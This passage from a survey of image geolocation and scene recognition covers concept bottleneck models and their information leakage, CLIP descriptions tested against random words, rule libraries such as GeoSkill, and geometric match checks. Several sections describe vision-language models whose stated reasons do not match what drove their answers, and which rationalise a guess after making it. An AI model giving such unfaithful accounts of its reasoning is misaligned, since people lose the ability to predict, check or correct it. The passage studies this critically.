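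The higher score suggests that the trained model, HoloGeo, depends less on landmarks, but it does not establish that the model's explanations became more faithful. A model rewarded for mentioning palm trees and road markings will mention them whether or not they affect its answer. Zhou, Li and colleagues also show attribution maps in which HoloGeo's attention is more evenly spread, but such maps also need to be checked.

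### One strip at a time

A sentence about tiles doesn't specify which part of the picture it refers to. *AnswerMap* (2026) describes a way to find out from the model's answers alone. A program cuts the picture into eight horizontal and eight vertical strips and shows the model one strip at a time, with a question such as "Are there tiles in this strip?" It records the probability p of a "yes" and multiplies the values for each row and column:

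value of a cell = p(its row) × p(its column)

If the top row gets 0.9 and the left column 0.8, the cell where they cross gets 0.72. This takes 16 questions for 64 cells. The model's general expectations about Portugal can't favour one part of the picture, because they are the same for every strip. But if there are tiles at the top left and the bottom right, the other two corners also score high, because their rows and columns contain tiles too.

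To test the maps, the researchers greyed out the eight highest-scoring cells and repeated a question the model had answered correctly. On questions about text in pictures, this changed 53% of a small Qwen model's answers, while greying out eight random cells changed 8%. Maps made by the older method of covering one cell at a time did nearly as well, at 49%, but needed four times as many questions.

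The maps can also help check whether a reason is grounded. When the Qwen model wrongly reported an object, its map usually had no clear peak. Of its 4,006 reports that an object was present, 223 were wrong. In a random pair of one right and one wrong report, the map for the right one had the higher peak about 83% of the time.

None of these pictures came from a geolocation test, but finding the tiles, covering them and asking again where the photograph was taken would work there too. These steps would work less well for a cue that has no particular position in the picture, such as the tilt and tint by which systems can recognise a photographer. Even when a cue has a position, the patches that affect the answer may be elsewhere. *Where To Look?* (Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh, 2026) traced which patches of a picture drove models' answers and found that they often lay outside the object in question.

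### People explain themselves afterwards too

People don't always give their real reasons either, so it would be unfair to hold models to that standard. The shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment sincerely gave reasons for their choice of stockings, though the stockings were identical. The same may be true of GeoGuessr players. Trevor Rainbolt, the professional who lost to PIGEON, located an almost entirely blue picture and said he could "never explain" how he had done it.

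The instructions for GeoRC asked the experts to write down their actual thought process, but nobody edited the signposts out of Casapu's photograph to see whether he would still choose Galicia. The experts did acknowledge their shortcuts, listing camera quality and visible parts of the Street View car among their reasons. A model that has learned to rely on a photographer's habits cannot be expected to include them in its stated reasons.

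There is some evidence of a real difference between people and models. *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) describes an experiment in which people and vision-language models first state a rule for a judgment and then make the judgment. It finds that models, unlike people, don't follow the rules they state. A rule stated beforehand is easier to test than an explanation given after a guess, and it leaves less room for rationalisation. But a rule about the colour of apples is much simpler than what Rainbolt knows about skies, so the finding may not apply to guessing locations.

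For many purposes, a model's stated reason can be useful even if the model didn't use it to choose the location. Talreja and colleagues point out that a non-expert can check whether the lane markings or writing that an explanation mentions are in the picture. Someone who sees flat, wide signposts there, and confirms elsewhere that Spain has them and Portugal doesn't, has good evidence for Galicia. That evidence is equally good if the model recognised the road in some other way and added the signposts to its explanation later.

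The user has to check the geography as well as the picture, and ask where else the same evidence would fit. The roadside post that Gemini 2.5 Pro took for German was really there and did have an orange reflector, but such a post also fits Czechia. A model that picks an answer first and then looks for support will leave that out. To counter this, Piper's prompt told o3 to keep two candidates until the end and to look for nearby regions with the same cues.

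Faithfulness matters when somebody wants to predict or change what the model will do. Talreja and colleagues hope that better explanations will let people protect their privacy by obscuring the details that reveal a location. For this to work, the explanation must include every cue the model actually relies on. When Xu and colleagues removed a cue that o3 had pointed out, the model still named the right country for 96% of the pictures.

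## Written rules on top of learned perception, 2020–2026

Written rules still work well for some people who locate photographs. One popular guide to GeoGuessr teaches beginners that Thai road signs stand on white wooden posts with a black section at the base. Greek bollards have a thick red rectangle on the front. Dashed white lines along the edge of the road are common in Denmark, Norway, Iceland and Sweden. For *G^3*, Luo, Biamby and colleagues (2022) extracted 3,832 such sentences from the guide, which covers 102 countries.

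A player can apply the rule about Thai posts immediately, even to a leaning post in the rain, because their visual system, trained by a lifetime of looking, finds the post. The rule only links the post to a country, so it doesn't have to define a post or specify how grey white paint can become before it stops being white. The builders of VISIONS and SPAM had to write rules both for finding objects and for drawing conclusions from them. Even a crude rule can work when the recognition it relies on is as reliable as a person's.

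It also helps that Thai signposts vary far less than kitchens do, because road authorities tend to buy posts of one pattern, much as engineers follow guidelines when they design airports.

Experienced players use rules, but they also have learned impressions they can't explain, so their success doesn't prove that the rules are mainly responsible for it. Testing the rules requires a program in which the learned part only outputs findings and a separate, human-readable part combines them.

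### Named findings inside a network

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split a network into two parts. The first scores a picture for concepts that people have named, and the second uses only those scores to give the answer. To recognise a kitchen, a version for rooms might add up its scores for "stove", "sink" and "bed", with positive weights for stove and sink and a negative weight for bed. If a chest of drawers produced a high stove score, a person could set that score to zero and see whether the answer was still "kitchen".

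The researchers tested the idea on birds and knees rather than rooms. For 200 species of bird, the concepts were 112 attributes such as wing colour. For X-rays of arthritic knees, they were ten signs that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs. One way to train such a network is to fit both parts together:

loss = (error in the answer) + λ × (sum of the errors in the concepts)

With a small λ, training prioritises correct answers over correct concepts. The alternatives are to fit the concepts first and then the answer, or to fit the two parts separately, training the second on the true concepts.

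| Training | Wrong species | Wrong species, backgrounds changed | Error in knee grade (scale 0–3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 62.7% | 0.441 |
| Both parts together | 19.9% | 48.2% | 0.418 |
| Concepts first, then answer | 24.3% | 49.6% | 0.418 |
| Parts fitted separately | 24.0% | 48.2% | 0.435 |

Using named concepts lowered accuracy by two to seven percentage points when identifying birds, but did not lower it when grading knee arthritis. The difference probably depends on how complete the list of concepts is. Doctors grade arthritis by signs like the ten used here, while the 112 bird attributes may leave out something that distinguishes two species of sparrow.

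For the third column, the researchers cut out each bird and pasted it onto a scene from the Places collection. Each species always appeared in the same kind of scene during training, but the researchers shuffled the scenes for the test, so a species from a forest path might turn up in a coffee shop. The ordinary network relied heavily on the scene. The concept networks relied on it less because many species share features such as a black wing, so each feature appeared against several backgrounds in training, but these networks still got nearly half the birds wrong.

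Correcting the concepts by hand also helped. Replacing two of the ten knee scores with the radiologists' values reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that the gains on birds are optimistic, because they had given every bird of a species the same attributes by majority vote.

How much of the model a person can read depends on the second part, which combines the findings. For birds, this was a weighted sum, which anyone can print. For knees, it was a small three-layer network, so a doctor could see and change the findings but not read the rule that combined them. A weighted sum was about as accurate on knees, but correcting the findings then helped less, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

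Someone also has to label the concepts in the training pictures. According to *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), newer versions avoid this by using a language model to propose the concepts and CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, to score them. *Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) still lists lower accuracy than ordinary networks as a common problem.

### A score for "four" that reveals odd and even

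A more serious problem is that a concept score can include information about things other than the concept. Suppose photographs without a stove get stove scores of 0.05 or 0.15, and the higher score is more common in rooms with tiled walls. The second part of the network can use that difference to recognise kitchens, so its printed weight for "stove" is partly a weight for tiles.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues demonstrated this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). They removed all the fours and fives, then trained a network to score the remaining digits on two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". The true value of both was always "no", which gave no information about whether a digit was odd or even. Yet a second network given only the two scores correctly classified 69% of digits as odd or even, compared with 50% for guessing.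 The scores measured how much each digit looked like a four or a five, which depends on its shape.

In another experiment, the right answer was "yes" when at least two of three independent facts were true, but the network had named concepts for only two. A program given the true values of those two facts would rank a random "yes" case above a random "no" case 87.5% of the time, counting ties as half. The network reached 99.9%. Because the researchers had trained both parts together, the scores for the two named concepts had come to include information about the third fact.

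*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines this kind of leakage with mutual information, the measure that FAB-MAP used for visual words:

I(concept score, answer) > I(true concept, answer)

When leakage occurs, the score contains more information about the answer than the concept itself could. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't make the network less accurate. Its test fits one simple classifier to the true concepts and another to the scores, and checks whether the second does better.

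Neither fitting the two parts one after the other nor rounding each score to yes or no fully solves the problem. Mahinpei and colleagues had already trained the concepts first in the digit experiment. They also found that a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could together carry a surprising amount of information about a picture. Margeloiu (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, had reported that learned concepts didn't seem to correspond to anything meaningful in the picture, although that finding rests on attribution maps, which can themselves be misleading.

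### Barber shops and random words

CLIP made it possible to write the findings as ordinary phrases. Menon and Vondrick (2022), in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, asked the language model GPT-3 which visible features distinguish each category. For a barber shop, one of them was a cash register. The score for a category is the average similarity between the picture and its n descriptions:

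score = (1 ÷ n) × sum over descriptions d of similarity(picture, d)

Menon and Vondrick's program, which matches images to descriptions written by GPT-3, looks like a rule system with learned perception. A person can read which descriptions matched and rewrite the wrong ones. For instance, GPT-3's description of a wedding had the groom in a tuxedo. When Menon and Vondrick added other clothing, such as a kimono or a dashiki, the program recognised many more weddings from other cultures. GPT-3 also made mistakes that are easy to spot in writing, such as describing a Vespa scooter as a wasp. On Places365, a test with 365 scene categories, descriptions raised the accuracy of a small version of CLIP from 37.4% to 39.9%.

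However, the program compared the picture with phrases that each included the category's name, such as "barber shop, which has a cash register", so it never tested for the cash register alone. *Waffling around for Performance* (Roth, Kim and colleagues, 2023) introduced WaffleCLIP, a method that kept the name and replaced the rest of the description with random words, such as "foot loud", or random characters.

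| Text compared with the picture | Places365 | Average of eight tests |
|---|---|---|
| Category name only | 39.1% | 57.3% |
| Name and GPT-3's descriptions | 40.5% | 58.6% |
| Name and randomly drawn descriptions, the same for every category | 40.3% | 58.2% |
| Name and random words or characters | 40.6% | 58.6% |

Nonsense text helped as much as the descriptions did, probably because CLIP's response to a name varies with the wording around it, and averaging over many wordings evens this out. Using only the best-matching description lowered accuracy, which supports this explanation. It should have worked if a detail such as a cash register were good evidence.

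The descriptions helped slightly, raising the average from 59.5% to 60.2% when added to random words and a general hint such as "place". But "barber shop, because of the cash register" can correctly describe the calculation and still be a poor explanation, since the random words "foot loud" would have led to the same answer. The same was true of some of SPAM's distance rules for hangars.

In *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?*, Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues (2024) removed the category names from the descriptions. Descriptions from a language model were then enough to identify 21.4% of the scenes in Places365, compared with 0.1% for descriptions assigned to categories at random. For 200 bird species, the figure was only 3.5%. So a written description of a kitchen contains usable evidence, perhaps because rooms differ in objects that have common names.

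Ma and colleagues then counted the category name once and used a few labelled pictures of each category to choose the five descriptions that best separated it from similar ones. This gave 42.7% accuracy on Places365, compared with 40.4% when the language model itself chose up to 40 descriptions. People could still read the descriptions, but the method had again chosen them by fitting examples.

### From a guidebook to a library of skills

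Luo and colleagues had tried something similar with the GeoGuessr guide. Their program, G³, scored each of the guide's 3,832 sentences for relevance to a Street View picture, then used the scores to compute a weighted average of numerical summaries of the sentences. A final layer combined this average with features from the picture and chose one of 90 countries. During training, a sentence counted as relevant if it mentioned the country where the picture was taken.

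| Text available to the program | Geolocation features | Geolocation and CLIP features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3% | 64.5% |
| Sentences from news articles | 65.6% | 60.4% |
| Guidebook | 67.3% | 63.6% |
| Guidebook, with training on relevance | 69.7% | 70.3% |

The guidebook added about five points over the picture alone, but most of that gain depended on the relevance training. Without that training, the guidebook added two points in one case and none in the other, where results also varied by several points between runs.

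One weakness of the training was that it treated a sentence about Ghanaian number plates as relevant to every picture from Ghana, including those without a car. The program could therefore learn to recognise Ghana in some other way and then pick sentences containing the word "Ghana". A useful control would be to train it the same way on sentences that name a country but describe nothing. The sentences it picked were often plausible even when its guess was wrong. For a picture from Hungary that it placed in Bulgaria, they included the one about Greek bollards.

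*NAVIG* (2025) describes a later system that learned from players' spoken reasoning as well as guidebooks. A language model that had been given the correct location turned the transcripts into step-by-step explanations. This keeps false conclusions out of the training data, but it also means the system learns from explanations that were completed using the answer.

GeoSkill, from April 2026, keeps its rules outside the model, where people can read and edit them. *Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models* describes a library of short written "skills", each with a region, a list of visual cues and a confidence between 0 and 1. One says that Cyrillic writing and dry steppe are not enough to choose Kazakhstan over Kyrgyzstan, and that mountains and number plates can help to separate them. GeoSkill works as follows:

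1. A vision-language model lists what it sees under fixed headings, such as script, road markings, poles and vegetation.
2. A search program finds the seven skills that best match the list, by wording and by meaning.
3. The system puts them in order, from rules about continents to rules about districts.
4. The model gives a location and has to support each main claim with something visible and with a skill.

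The first 1,080 skills came from explanations by champion players. A second model, GPT-5.2, then analysed the system's failures, wrote new skills, merged similar ones and deleted unreliable ones. After three rounds the library had 1,425 skills, and neither model's weights had changed.

On the GeoRC scenes, GeoSkill placed 16.5% of pictures within 25 kilometres and 68.3% within 750, compared with 15.8% and 62.5% for GPT-5.2 alone. Its recall of 63 on the experts' explanations was well above the 41 to 51 of five other geolocation systems. The paper's own controls show how much of this came from the skills:

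| Skills given to the model | Within 25 km | Within 200 km | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9% | 24.4% | 58.5 |
| Chosen at random | 11.8% | 27.1% | 59.0 |
| Relevant, in random order | 15.4% | 32.1% | 61.5 |
| Relevant, in order | 16.5% | 34.2% | 63.2 |

The underlying model had a recall of 58.5 without any skills, so most of GeoSkill's lead over the other systems came from using a stronger model. Part of the remaining gain in recall may reflect a better idea of what champions tend to mention, since the seed skills came from champions' explanations. The gain in accuracy is more convincing because relevant skills helped far more than random ones, whereas GPT-3's descriptions had failed the same control.

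The champions' original rules were less useful than the revised ones. With only the first 1,080 skills, the system placed 12.5% of pictures within 25 kilometres, and its recall was 56, lower than with no skills. Most of the improvement came after GPT-5.2 had revised the library against pictures with known locations. The builders of VISIONS had also revised their rules by trial and error, but by hand and with only a few photographs.

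Training and web search can also help a model locate photographs. Using written skills, GeoSkill placed 34.5% of the Im2GPS3k photographs within 25 kilometres of their true locations, slightly fewer than GPT-5.2 alone. In *REVERSE*, Li, Jia and colleagues (2026) reached 48.3% with a much smaller model by training it on four million pictures with known locations and teaching it to search the web.

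### A rule about rigid scenes

Place recognition has kept one explicit rule throughout. If two photographs show the same rigid scene, a single change of viewpoint must account for the positions of all the points they share. For a flat surface such as a house front, the change moves a point (x, y) to a new position (x′, y′):

x′ = (h₁x + h₂y + h₃) ÷ (h₇x + h₈y + 1)

y′ = (h₄x + h₅y + h₆) ÷ (h₇x + h₈y + 1)

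The eight numbers h are the same for every point. Each pair of matching points gives two equations, so four pairs are enough to calculate them. Many of the proposed pairs are wrong, however, so programs use a method called RANSAC, short for random sample consensus:

1. Find small patches in the two pictures that look alike, and pair them up.
2. Choose four pairs at random and calculate h.
3. Count the inliers, which are the pairs that agree with this h to within a few pixels.
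4. Repeat many times and keep the h with the most inliers.
5. Accept the match if the number or share of inliers is high enough.

If half the pairs are right, all four chosen pairs will be right once in 16 tries on average, and 72 tries give a 99% chance of at least one such choice. If only a fifth are right, reaching that 99% chance takes about 2,900 tries. *Mathematical Analysis of Image Matching Techniques* (2026) notes that a stricter pixel limit makes the check more reliable but rejects more pairs.

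*EventGeM* (2026) describes a system that still ranks places by counting inliers. The paper notes that the formula is exact only for a flat scene or a camera that turns in place, so the system uses the inlier count but does not treat h as a measurement of the camera's movement. For scenes with depth, a related rule requires each point in one picture to fall on a particular line in the other.

Like the catalogue of corners for line drawings, this rule follows from how solid shapes project onto a picture, so it doesn't depend on what streets look like. Learned networks now usually find the points that the rule combines. Two views of one scene must agree, but views of different places can also agree by accident. *Evaluation of Visual Place Recognition Methods for Image Pair Retrieval* (Haitz, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of opposite sides of a Caterpillar vehicle, where similar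 wheels appear in similar positions.

The check used to improve nearly every system. Sferrazza, Berton and colleagues (2025), in *To Match or Not to Match*, tried 18 ways of matching points on the 100 best candidates from MegaLoc, the system that later struggled in the Queensland forests. Recall at 1 changed as follows:

| Test | MegaLoc alone | With the best geometric check |
|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh streets | 94.1% | 88.8% |
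| Shopping mall | 87.7% | 94.8% |
| San Francisco at night | 52.8% | 61.8% |
| San Francisco, view partly blocked | 51.3% | 60.5% |

In one failure, the right pair of pictures had seven inliers and a wrong pair had 26. Some of the loss in Pittsburgh may come from the scoring, since a picture of the same building taken 30 metres away can have many inliers and still count as wrong. Sferrazza and colleagues suggest reordering the candidates only when MegaLoc's first choice has too few inliers to be trusted.

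A robot building a map still needs a check of this kind to reject false matches. *ROVER* (2025) reports that similarity between whole images was not enough to reject them in repetitive surroundings. Its method also uses the robot's path, and on average it did better than counting inliers.

Learned models of geometry, such as MASt3R, are beginning to take over the check itself. From two pictures, these networks estimate the three-dimensional position of what each pixel shows. *V3DSAM* (2026) describes how recent mapping systems differ. One still uses the share of inliers, another judges a match by how well MASt3R can pair up the two pictures, and a third reads a signal from inside a similar network.

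In *UniLoop*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier on MASt3R's internal activity to output the probability that two pictures show the same place. They trained it on pairs that look alike but come from different places. On about 330,000 pairs of street pictures, it scored 95.6 out of 100 for average precision, which measures how well it ranks true matches above false ones. It beat the geometric checks they compared it with. UniLoop still uses MASt3R's geometry estimates to work out how the camera moved between the pictures.

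The classifier's training and test pairs both came from the Mapillary street collection, which gave it an advantage over a rule that needs no examples. Yu and colleagues did not test the classifier indoors, but they did test the part of UniLoop that finds candidates. In a shopping mall, its recall at 1 was 64.0%, compared with 87.7% for MegaLoc. A geometric check is also easier to inspect, because one can draw a line between each pair of inliers and see whether they join the same window frames. The classifier gives only a probability, so finding out why it accepted a match would require the same experiments as for any other network.
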